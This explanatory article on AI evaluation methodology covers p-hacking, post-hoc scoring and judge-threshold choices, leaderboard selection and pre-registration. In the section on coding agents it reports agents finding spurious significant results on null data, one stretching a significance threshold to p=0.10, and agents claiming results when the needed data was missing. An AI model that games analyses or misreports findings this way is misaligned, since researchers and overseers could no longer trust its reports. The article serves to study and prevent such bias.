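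A pilot can tempt researchers to lower the requirement to whatever the judge can manage. If a study needs rankings that repeat 99% of the time, a judge at 80% should fail, and that result is a reason to change the method. Zhu and Zhang suggest combining several rankings of the same candidates into one, with the number of rankings and the method of combining them fixed beforehand. In their simulation, two such combined rankings matched exactly 94% of the time with three calls each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. The simulation used the variation of a single provider's model, so another judge would need its own pilot before researchers settled on nine calls.

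## How choosing the scoring rule after seeing results inflates them

Zhu and Zhang had ruled out switching to a more flattering metric, so they reported that their judge had failed its replay test. Without such a rule, a researcher could have reported the 98.6% agreement on the order within pairs instead, and sincerely argued that this was the result that mattered.

P-hacking means trying analyses until one looks good. The name comes from the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. People who p-hack often don't know they are doing it. Gelman (2017) published a letter from someone whose professors had provided a dataset with no research question and asked for an email "when you find something significant". The letter writer thought the professors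 were good, smart people with no malicious intent.

### How honest checking becomes biased

In the running example, 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful and Judge B flags 78. Suppose the threshold is 4.5%. The measured rate of 7.8% fails, so the tester suspects false alarms and rereads the flagged responses. She finds 38 harmless ones, corrects their labels and reports 4.0%, which passes. Her corrections were all right, but the true rate is 5.0%, so the model should have failed. She missed 10 harmful responses because she never reread the 922 that the judge had not flagged. If the first figure had been 4.0%, she would probably not have reread anything.

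Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, state the problem formally. Write q for an analysis and p_q for its p-value. If there is no effect and someone fixed q without looking at the data, then

Pr(p_q ≤ 0.05) ≤ 0.05

Now let Q be the analysis that the researcher picks after looking at the results. Readers see p_q only when Q = q, and the probability that p_q ≤ 0.05 given that Q = q can be much higher than 5%.

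Their example is a study of how a minimum wage affects employment, in which the analyst can look at teenagers or adults. If there is no effect on either group and the two estimates are independent and equally precise, an analyst who tests only the group with the larger apparent effect gets a significant result at the 5% level 9.75% of the time. That is the same false positive rate as testing both groups and counting a significant result in either. A safety tester does the same if she compares two models on fraud requests and on violent requests, notices a bigger gap on fraud, and tests only that gap.

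### The arithmetic of many tries

If there is no real effect, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that k independent tests produce at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If there are no real effects, ten independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Picking the highest of several scores causes a similar inflation. Suppose a model's true score is 50% and a tester measures it on 200 items. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points. If she takes ten independent measurements, each on 200 new items, the highest is on average 5.4 points (1.54 standard errors) above the true score.

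| Independent tries | Chance of at least one false positive | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points |
| 2 | 10% | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 23% | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 40% | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 64% | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 99% | 8.9 points |

Underestimating a violation rate makes a model look safer. If a model's true rate is 5% and each measurement uses 1,000 responses, the lowest of ten measurements averages about 4.0%. There is a 46% chance that at least one of the ten falls below a 4% threshold.

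The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Ten independent tests at the 0.5% level have a combined false positive rate of just under 5%. But the number of tests includes those the analyst would have run if the earlier ones had failed. If she was ready to run ten independent tests at the 5% level, her false positive rate is about 40%, even if the first one succeeds and she stops there.

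Ten scoring rules applied to the same 200 responses are not ten independent measurements. If the model happened to get easy items, it will score well under all the rules. Suppose the errors of any two rules have correlation ρ. The error of rule i can then be written as

standard error × (√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ)

where Z is the luck that all the rules share and Eᵢ is the luck of rule i alone. These are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Picking the best rule exploits only the Eᵢ, because Z is the same whichever rule the tester picks. The average excess from ten rules is therefore 5.4 × √(1 − ρ) points.

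If all the rules label about half the responses safe and any two of them disagree on a share d of the responses, then ρ = 1 − 2d. When they disagree on 10% of responses, ρ is 0.8 and the excess is 2.4 points. When they disagree on 5%, the excess is 1.7 points. The chance of a false positive also drops, to between 5% and 40%.

This calculation assumes that all the rules are equally lenient on average. If one is more lenient, a tester who chooses it gains the whole difference, and a larger sample doesn't reduce that gain. For example, one model's violation rate varied across Zhang's 12 judge prompts by far more than sampling error could explain. Rescoring therefore reduces the inflation from luck but can leave much more inflation from real differences between the rules.

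### Where the choices enter

An AI evaluation offers many places to make such a choice:

| Choice | Examples of defensible alternatives |
|---|---|
| Prompt to the model | Lettered options or an open question |
| Judge's prompt | Different wordings of one definition of harm |
| Answer parser | The first letter in the response or the last |
| Exclusions | Count unreadable answers and refusals, or drop them |
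| Cut-off | The judge's score at which a response counts as harmful |
| Benchmark subset | All items, or only those that every model answered |
| Model version | Any of several candidates from the end of training |

Even two options for each of the seven choices give 128 combinations. A tester who changes one thing at a time and stops when the result looks right is searching the same set of combinations, though few people would try them all. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) compare adjusting prompts until a model gives a desired output to p-hacking. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, add decoding parameters and output format to the things a researcher can tune. As a remedy, they propose registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet.

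### Tuning a judge's cut-off on the test set

Many judges return a score, and the tester picks a cut-off above which a response counts as harmful. Testers often try every cut-off on the human-labelled set, keep the most accurate one, and report its accuracy on that same set. The reported accuracy is too high on average, because the chosen cut-off reflects chance patterns in those labels as well as the judge's real ability.

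The clearest case is a judge that assigns scores at random. Its true accuracy on a balanced set is 50% at any cut-off. Suppose the set has m harmful and m harmless responses, and the tester lowers the cut-off from the top, flagging one more response at a time. Each harmful response she flags makes the judge right about one more case, and each harmless one makes it wrong about one more. The running total of harmful flags minus harmless flags starts at zero and ends at zero, but somewhere in between it almost always rises above zero by chance. The tester stops at the peak. The average height of the peak is

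M = ½ × (4ᵐ / C(2m, m) − 1)

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from 2m, and the apparent accuracy is 50% + M/(2m). With 20 labelled responses this useless judge appears 61.7% accurate on average, with 100 it appears 55.8% accurate, and with 1,000 it appears 51.9% accurate.

Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results usually inflates a good judge's accuracy less than a weaker judge's, because only a few cut-offs come close to the good judge's best one. Accuracy is also inflated when a tester tries several judge prompts on the labelled set and reports the accuracy of the best one. To avoid this, the tester can choose the cut-off or prompt on one part of the labelled set and report accuracy on another part that played no role in the choice.

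In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) trained a small language model in several ways. For two of the methods, they chose a training setting, the learning rate, by trying four values and comparing accuracy on 500 mathematics problems. The final test used 4,499 other problems. For one method, the winning value scored 50.6% on the 500 problems, 2.0 points above the untrained model, but the method's advantage was only 0.2 points on the new problems. For the other method, the winner was 0.4 points below the untrained model on both sets. Selection doesn't inflate every result, and the pilots were single runs, but reporting the first method's accuracy on the 500 problems would have greatly overstated its improvement.

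### Evidence from people and from labels

In the 2011 article *False-Positive Psychology*, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated psychology experiments with no real effect and let the analyst take four ordinary liberties: choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants after a first look at the results, controlling for gender, and dropping one of three conditions. An analyst who took all four found a significant result about 61% of the time.

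Data Colada, the blog that the three run, describes another common way to get a significant result. If the whole sample shows no significant effect, the researcher checks only women, then only young people, then only Republicans. The nearest equivalent in a safety test is to break the results down by category of harm. Each category has its own requests, so the errors are close to independent, and a tester who checks ten categories and reports any significant one has about a 40% chance of a false positive.

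Using a language model as the labeller gives researchers more flexibility. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies and formed 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 language models, using at least five prompts per task and 13 million labels in total. They treated the conclusion from the human labels as correct.

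For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, at least one combination still produced a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses. Each of these models had a false positive rate of about 27%, so if errors were independent, the 35 combinations would have produced at least one false positive for nearly every hypothesis. The observed rate is lower because the models tend to err on the same hypotheses, which limits what a search can find.

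These figures describe what a researcher could obtain by searching, not how often researchers search. In the same study, someone who used a single reasonable combination without searching would still reach a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases with the best models and about 50% with the smallest. Fixing the labeller in advance therefore removes the choice but not the labeller's errors, which need the corrections for an imperfect judge described earlier.

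Both sets of numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat. A hypothesis counted as having no effect if the human labels gave a p-value above 0.05, so when that p-value was 0.06, a labeller who disagreed with the human labels on very few items could produce a false positive. False positive rates approached 70% for hypotheses near the threshold. But error rates were still substantial far from it, so borderline cases don't account for the whole result.

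The prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted, on their own, for under 1% of the variation explained by the researchers' statistical model. They recommend pre-registering the model, the prompts and the decoding settings, and reporting every combination tested. A specification curve is one way to report them all.

### Evidence from a leaderboard

Choosing among model versions inflates results in the same way. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes, let some companies test several versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard.

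"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test in which the same model was submitted to Chatbot Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of about 21 points either way. That margin implies a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true level on average.

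In a second test, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well on internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be real, so companies have a legitimate reason to test several versions and release the best one. But it is a mistake to treat the winning score as an estimate of how good the model is, because a fresh round of votes would usually give a lower score.

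The paper is limited as evidence about any particular company. The researchers couldn't see the scores of the private versions, so they don't know how much Meta or anyone else gained. They disclose that several of them had submitted models to the site through Cohere, which competes on it. But the argument that the best of several noisy scores is too high doesn't depend on private data. The researchers ask the site to publish every score, including those of versions that the company drops, and to cap private testing at, for example, three versions at a time. A developer that runs a safety test on several candidate models before release faces the same temptation to report only the best score, and could decide on its own to publish them all.

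### Evidence from coding agents

Researchers increasingly leave the analysis to coding agents, language models that write and run programs. An agent can try dozens of analyses in the time a person takes for one. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four leading agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked each for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 54% of runs and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. By the formula above, a person would have to run about 15 independent tests to have a 54% chance of a significant result, and about 41 to have an 88% chance.

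The instruction practically invites a search, so these rates are weak evidence about how an agent with a precise task would behave. The agents' behaviour varied more on real data. On a well-known minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. In an analysis of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents also corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this did not restore the guarantee because they chose which tests to correct for after looking at the data.

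Unlike a person, an agent can be reset and run again. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on subsamples of the data and measure how often it picks the same analysis, both when the result is favourable and overall. They use the ratio of these two rates to correct the p-value, which brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5% in their simulations. The method requires the instructions to stay fixed, because rerunning the agent can't reproduce a person's decision to rewrite the prompt after reading the first result.

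*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Asher et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told agents to look among defensible analyses for the result closest to a hypothesis, with 20 runs per condition. With this instruction, the share of estimates that were significant in the expected direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for OpenAI's Codex, with overlapping intervals for both. Claude Code also changed its stated conclusions, which a reader who checked only the estimates would have missed. In one run, it stretched the significance threshold to accommodate a p-value of 0.10.

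Pressure to confirm can also lead an agent to give a result when none is available. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), some tasks lacked the data or code needed to reproduce a published finding, and the right answer was to point this out. Claude Code did so every time under neutral instructions and 70% of the time when the prompt encouraged it to confirm the finding. Codex dropped from 90% to 60%. Their accuracy across all tasks held steady or improved, so an overall score would have hidden these drops.

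### When a change after the results is right

A rule written in advance can still be wrong. Gringras's scoring program read the pronoun "I" as an answer. If he had refused to fix it because he had written it before seeing the results, he would have published a greatly exaggerated gap between two products. Nobody can foresee every form a model's answers will take, so a ban on later changes would sometimes force researchers to report wrong numbers.

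Zhao and colleagues faced a similar problem in the same study, in which they trained a small language model with reinforcement learning. Their training method limits what the finished model can reveal about any one training problem. One of their tests was CommonsenseQA, a set of 1,221 multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge. The original scoring program recognised an answer in only 64% of the untrained model's responses, partly because it rejected responses that discussed several options before settling on one. They wrote a second rule that reads the last explicit statement of the answer, and scored the same saved responses with both rules.

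| Model | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.2% | 66.7% |
| Private reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| Private training on the model's own correct answers | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without privacy | 77.3% | 77.3% |

The researchers' method improved on the untrained model by 24.7 points under the original rule, but by only 4.7 points under the revised rule. The gain from training on the model's own correct answers fell from 6.2 points to zero. Most of the apparent improvement had come from teaching the model to state its answer in a form that the answer-extraction program could read. This is unsurprising, since the reinforcement learning had used the same program to reward the model.

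The researchers wrote the revised rule after seeing the original scores of four of the models they compared, so they could have shaped it to give a convenient answer. Several precautions reduce this concern. Before rescoring anything, they froze the rule with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They then applied the rule to every model, including one they hadn't yet evaluated. They kept the original score as the primary result, reported the two side by side, and labelled the new one post hoc. The change also cut their own headline figure by four fifths, although that doesn't show that the new rule is right.

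The check on the revised rule is weaker. AI agents, not people, compared 40 of the changed readings with the responses and found no errors. By the bound for a clean run, the error rate could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers also calculated that their method would still lead by 3.0 points if the untrained model had been right in all 21 cases that the new rule couldn't read. That calculation covers the unreadable answers but not any that the rule misread.

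Their revision for the MATH benchmark was better designed. They developed a more forgiving rule using only the untrained model's answers, so they couldn't see how it would affect the comparison. Two audits, in which the checkers didn't know which model had produced each response, led to corrections before the researchers rescored the trained models. The gain over the untrained model fell from 2.5 to 1.3 points. (Developing a rule on one model's answers has a cost of its own, because the rule may fit that model's habits better than the others'.)

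Changing the scoring rule after seeing the results is acceptable when other people can see that the reason for the change doesn't depend on which result it produces. The tester should be able to point to responses that the old rule scored wrongly and explain why, in terms that would apply equally if the error had favoured her. Where possible, she should write the new rule without seeing the comparison. She should then freeze it, apply it to every model, and publish both sets of scores with the date of the change. Zhao and colleagues include a table showing what they had already seen when they made each decision in the study, including less flattering ones such as adding two training runs after inspecting the first two.

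If the new rule turns a fail into a pass, disclosing the change is not enough, because the tester has still chosen the rule and tested the model on the same responses. She should freeze the rule and run it on new responses, where the ordinary calculations apply again because the rule was fixed in advance. She should also check for errors among both the flagged and the passed responses. The tester who reread Judge B's 78 flags would also have needed to read about 240 of the 922 passed responses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 that the judge had missed.

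## What a pre-registration of an AI evaluation fixes

Zhao and colleagues froze their revised scoring rule before they rescored anything. In a pre-registration, testers fix the whole evaluation before they have any results. A good entry is specific enough that someone outside the team could apply it to the raw responses and get the same number.

### What testers write down

The hypothesis has to be a claim that the results could contradict, such as "Fewer than 8% of this model's responses to these requests are harmful" rather than "the model is safe". Testers should also say which analyses are exploratory. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, has four registered hypotheses, one of which compares refusals of the same request in Modern Standard Arabic and in Iraqi Arabic. All its other analyses count as exploratory.

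A model's public name is too vague for a registration because providers can update the model behind it. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers recorded the exact version of each model, and their program checked it against the identifier returned with each response and stopped if the two differed. The same entry should include settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, and the limit on output length, which probably cut off some of Gemini's answers in Gringras's tests. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four registered studies of software built around a language model, also fixes the graphics card and its driver. The researchers allowed themselves one change of card and driver before a set point in the run, and they had to make that change.

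Testers name the dataset and its version, or attach the list of items, and state how many responses they will collect for each item. They include every prompt for the model and the judge word for word, because Zhang's judge prompts showed that wording alone can change a violation rate. They should also attach the scoring program, because a description such as "extract the chosen letter" could mean taking either the first letter in a response or the last.

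The entry for the judge should state its version, the labelled set for checking it, the accuracy it must reach, and what happens if it falls short. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests language models for harmful omissions in medical answers, registered a rule to revise one judge's prompt if its kappa against physicians fell below 0.60, but never ran the check. The physicians had labelled 100 responses to validate a different judge, and only seven of those had scores from this one. The paper discloses this in a table that lists each registered test beside the one that was run.

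Testers who haven't settled the judging rules can still register the rest of their plan. Under the *Qistas* plan, the researchers run one part of the test and store the responses, but score nothing until they have registered the rubric and the required agreement as a dated amendment. This is a reasonable compromise, but it would be stronger if the people writing the rubric had not read the stored responses.

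Rules for invalid outputs often matter. Thomas and colleagues registered theirs in full. An output was invalid if their program could not read a label, found more than one, found one outside the allowed set, or got the wrong number of labels for a batch. They reran each invalid output once with the same settings and then dropped it, and they discarded any model with more than 50% invalid outputs. In *IatroBench*, the registered rule excluded empty outputs, but the researchers gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a harm score of 4. Under the registered analysis, which also averaged the scores within each scenario, five of the six models pass the main test and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08).

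Testers register the metric, the threshold and the analysis together, and name the unit of analysis. In *Qistas*, the unit is a group of related items, never a single response. The researchers query each item three times, count a refusal if at least two responses are refusals, and repeat the whole test. They treat a hypothesis as supported only if the result is significant in both runs. Both runs use the same items, so the repeat guards against random variation in the responses but not against an unlucky choice of items.

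A stopping rule fixes when testing ends and what happens to runs that break off. Without one, a tester can abandon a run that is going badly and start again. To prevent this in audits of AI research agents, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose that auditors fix the total false positive rate in advance and divide it among a set number of audits. Every audit they start would use up its share, even if they never finish it.

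### A sample registration for Judge B

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a chatbot helps with fraud, and Judge B will label the responses. A short registration could look like this:

| Entry | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Fewer than 8% of the chatbot's responses to fraud requests are harmful |
| Model | Exact version, checked on every call; temperature 1; at most 4,000 output tokens |
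| Items | The 2,000 requests in the attached list, one response each |
| Prompts | Attached word for word, for the chatbot and for the judge |
| Scoring rule | "Harmful" means that a reader could follow the response to commit the fraud; the attached program reads the judge's label |
| Judge | Judge B, exact version, checked against labels that two people have agreed |
| Required accuracy | Judge B flags at least 152 of 200 harmful responses and at most 74 of 1,500 harmless ones; if it fails, two people label all 2,000 responses |
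| Invalid outputs | Count an empty chatbot response as harmless and report the number; rerun an unreadable judgement once, then count it as a flag, here and in the labelled set |
| Metric | Violation rate after the Rogan–Gladen correction |
| Threshold | Pass if the one-sided 95% upper bound is below 8% |
| Stopping rule | One run; repeat calls that fail for technical reasons; add no requests |
| Other analyses | Exploratory, including results by type of fraud |

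The required counts come from a minimum sensitivity of 70% and a minimum specificity of 94%. The tester can't simply check that the measured figures are above these minimums, because a judge exactly at the minimum would pass about half the time. Let s₀ be the minimum and s₁ the sensitivity she expects. To fail a judge at s₀ 95% of the time and pass a judge at s₁ 90% of the time, the number of harmful examples has to be about

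n = [(1.645 × √(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 1.28 × √(s₁(1 − s₁))) / (s₁ − s₀)]²

With s₀ at 70% and s₁ at 80%, n is about 160. The sample registration uses 200 because the judge also has to pass on specificity. A judge with 70% sensitivity catches 152 or more of 200 harmful responses about 4% of the time, and Judge B does so about 93% of the time. On the 1,500 harmless responses, a judge with 94% specificity passes about 4% of the time, and Judge B passes about 97% of the time. Judge B therefore meets both requirements about 90% of the time, which is the pass rate Zhu and Zhang recommend for a good judge. The 50 harmful responses in the running example would have been far too few. To keep the same protection against a judge with 70% sensitivity, the tester would have to require 41 catches out of 50, and Judge B would reach that only 44% of the time.

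Finding 200 harmful responses by random sampling takes about 4,000 labels if 5% of responses are harmful. The tester could instead take harmful responses from a version of the chatbot without safeguards, but those may be more blatant and so easier to catch. The registration should state where the harmful responses will come from.

If Judge B then flags 156 of the 2,000 responses, and its measured sensitivity and specificity are exactly 80% and 96%, the corrected rate is 5.0% and the upper bound is 6.7%, so the chatbot passes. With this design, a chatbot with a true rate of 5% passes about 89% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% about 6%.

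### Proving the date

A registration only helps if readers can trust that it came before the results. Researchers usually deposit it in a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which records the date. They can keep the text private for a time. The timestamp shows that the text existed on that date, but not that the researchers had no results by then or hadn't deposited several other plans as well.

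Safety testers often can't publish their test items, because the items would help attackers or end up in training data. They can instead leave a sealed copy with an outside party, but the recorded date is then only as reliable as that party. A file in the testers' own version-control system is weak evidence of when the items were written, since the testers can set the dates on its entries themselves.

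Testers can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file. When they later release the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has edited the text. The hash reveals nothing about a long document, but a reader could guess a very short one by hashing every plausible version, so testers should add a random string before hashing. Because a hash doesn't contain a date, testers have to publish it somewhere that records the date and that they can't alter afterwards.

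*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has a table of dated protocol files with their hashes and outcomes. It includes one experiment that was registered but never run and another that found nothing, both of which selective reporting would usually hide. But the table gives only the first 8 or 16 of each hash's 64 digits, and for some protocols it refers to a notes file instead. Eight digits are too few, because someone could write two different plans and make 100,000 trivially different copies of each, for example by changing spaces. There is a 90% chance that some copy of the first plan would share its first eight digits with some copy of the second. The person could publish those digits and later reveal whichever plan had worked. With 16 digits, the same trick is still possible but takes billions of copies. Nothing suggests that anyone did this here, but printing all 64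 digits would rule it out.

Proving when a plan was written does not show that the researchers followed it. Someone has to compare the plan with the report, which is possible only if both are public or an outsider has seen both.

### PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval* (2026), build registration into a general procedure for evaluating AI systems. It has six phases:

1. State the purpose, the technical objectives, the resources and the risks.
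2. Choose the evaluation methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write the project plan and register everything so far.
4. Set up the experiment, run pilots and collect the data.
5. Analyse the data, first as planned and then to check the assumptions.
6. Draw conclusions, review the process and deposit a final report.

Evaluators list and explain every deviation from the registered plan in the final report. The plan and the report can be published or shared only with a review board or a trusted third party. Carro and colleagues accept deviations that evaluators explain, and see the procedure as a cycle in which one round of testing can change the goals of the next.

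PREP-Eval schedules the pilot after registration, which is too late to catch an unattainable requirement like Zhu and Zhang's before testers commit to it. Evaluators can change the plan after a pilot and record the change, but it would be cleaner to run the pilot on separate data and register afterwards.

In one of the six worked cases, a police force is deciding whether to replace its face recognition system, A, with a newer one, B. The systems search recordings from airports and stations for suspects. Three evaluators have 18 weeks and $100,000. They will run both systems on the same recordings with default settings, compare the outputs with human labels, and report sensitivity, specificity, accuracy, balanced accuracy and the F-score. They avoid public benchmarks because the systems may have been trained on them. They register the plan on the organisation's website and invite comments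 from the police, transport authorities and civil rights groups before they collect any data.

The case is fictional, but it shows what reviewers can catch at this stage. The plan calls for 1,000 hours of video at one image per second, which it counts as 360,000 images instead of 3.6 million. It also calls for estimates with an error below 1% for every combination of three genders, five age groups and ten racial categories, which makes 150 groups with ten faces each. If a system recognises 90% of the people in a group, a sample of ten people gives a standard error of more than 9 points, and getting it down to 1 point would take 900 people per group. With five metrics and 150 groups, there would also be 750 comparisons between the systems, and about 38 of them would be significant at the 5% level even if the systems were equally good. The plan doesn't mention a correction for this. All three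 problems are much easier to fix before the data are collected.

The other five cases apply the procedure to already published studies, so none of the six tests what happens when evaluators register under PREP-Eval and then carry out the plan. Carro and colleagues leave open who would receive the registrations and how to handle proprietary or dangerous information. They also advise against using the procedure for very short projects, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods.

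### Vaccaro's case and the private run

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for registration in studies that treat AI agents as participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. These experiments are risky because researchers have as much freedom in designing them as psychologists do, and an extra run takes seconds and costs pennies. In psychology, the cost of recruiting people limits how many versions a researcher can try.

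To show how much design choices can change a result, she tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She tested 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On her index, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The combinations scored from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as proof that the effect was robust. Part of this spread comes from real differences between models and between questions, not from researcher freedom, and a careful study would average over the five questions instead of choosing one.

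In Vaccaro's registration template, researchers give exact model versions, settings, verbatim prompts, and the judge's prompt and version, and they say how they will treat refusals. If they plan to adjust the design after a pilot, they write the adjustment as a rule, such as adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and attest that they haven't started collecting data.

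The last two entries address a problem specific to language models. A psychologist who registers a study usually has no data yet, because nobody has recruited the participants, but anyone can run a released model at any time. Suppose a tester privately tries ten judge prompts, registers the one that gave the lowest violation rate, and then runs the official test on the same requests. Even though she registered the prompt before the official run, she will get nearly the same low rate, because that run repeats both the prompt's leniency and its luck on those requests.

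John Horton and colleagues argued that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because nothing else limits the search for a favorable result. She compares them to reviews of published studies, which researchers now commonly register even though the data exist before they start. Her argument is a good reason to ask for a history of the pilot runs, but readers can't check that history. As Vaccaro concedes, researchers can lie about it. They may also forget runs that they never thought of as experiments.

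### Registering now and testing the next model

Thomas and colleagues remove the need to trust the researcher by making a private run before registration impossible. The researcher develops the procedure on current models and registers it with a rule for choosing a future model. She then runs the registered analysis on the first eligible model released after registration. Nobody outside the company that releases the model could have tuned the procedure on it beforehand.

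The rule for choosing models has to be precise enough for a third party to decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families, setting price limits or minimum benchmark scores, and stating what happens when a new family appears or the chosen model returns too many invalid outputs.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect. In the first, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-written. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share of AI-written ones should be zero. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and decided which day had fewer calories. In the full dataset, the later day had fewer calories half the time. The researchers then took the role of a dishonest researcher who wants to find AI-written reviews, or a diet that works. They tried 11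 configurations, which included leading instructions, labelled examples, different temperatures and batches of ten items. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

The researchers ran the configurations on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, registered the study on 25 March 2026, and later added six new models. For every successful manipulation, they checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released. The registered test used the first new model, Grok 4.20, which xAI released six days after registration.

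| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful manipulations with a later model to check | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
| Registered test: failed on Grok 4.20 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

In the registered test, six of the seven manipulations failed to carry over. With so small a sample, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%, so the test is consistent with the earlier figures but adds little to them. All seven had worked on GPT-5.4, which came out shortly before the registration and was not on its list of existing models. This deviation did not inflate the failure rate, since the paper's table shows that five manipulations worked on GPT-5.3, the newest listed model, and none of those five worked on Grok 4.20.

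The protocol held up fairly well against a researcher who chooses her configuration strategically. At least 60% of manipulations still failed when she registered the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. With models from a single company, at least half failed, although those samples are small. Thomas and colleagues also resampled the diaries to create real differences, and the next model confirmed them about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The median wait for an eligible model would have been 10.3 days.

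The food diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model guessing at random would pick the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so many of the "manipulations" were probably luck. Across all the models and configurations in that task, 24% of runs reached 53 correct picks, and after a success on one model, the next model reached it 27% of the time. A success therefore predicted almost nothing about the next model, and fresh food diaries might have exposed many of these false results without any new model. The peer reviews are a better test because a sound judge should almost never call them AI-written. Four of the six manipulations that carried over in the peer review task put ten reviews into one prompt, which suggests that several companies' models share some weaknesses.

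More than a quarter of manipulations carried over in both tasks, so a researcher who secretly registers several configurations has a good chance that at least one will carry over. With five configurations, each with an independent 27% chance, the probability would be about 80%. Thomas and colleagues point out that registries guard against this, with AsPredicted flagging and blocking near-duplicate submissions and OSF making registrations public after an embargo. The carry-over evidence also comes from only two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each.

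### When one particular model is at stake

The protocol suits researchers who use language models as instruments, because they usually don't care which model does the labelling. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs results on that model. Results on the next model would describe a different system and arrive after the decision.

A developer can pre-register a test of its own release candidate by finalizing the evaluation using its previous model, publishing a hash of the plan, and running the test once on the finished candidate. This works only if the developer doesn't run the test on unfinished versions of the candidate, which probably resemble the final model more than different companies' models resemble each other. If the candidate fails and the developer trains it further, the next run is a second attempt. The plan should state how many attempts there will be and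 how the threshold tightens with each one.

Held-out items are another substitute. The tester develops the procedure on one part of the items, registers the claims, and scores the other part once. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, did this with 13 predictions. For each one, the researchers recorded the direction, the range that would count as a success, and the wording they would publish if it failed. Nine came out as specified. The other four show how much can change between development and a fair test, even when researchers fix everything carefully.

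Held-out items remove the advantage of tuning to particular requests, but they do not correct a lenient scoring rule. A judge prompt that misses half the harmful responses on the development items will probably miss about half on the held-out items too. The tester therefore needs human labels on a sample of the held-out responses, including some the judge passed. Held-out items also lose their value once the developer has seen the results and adjusted the model.

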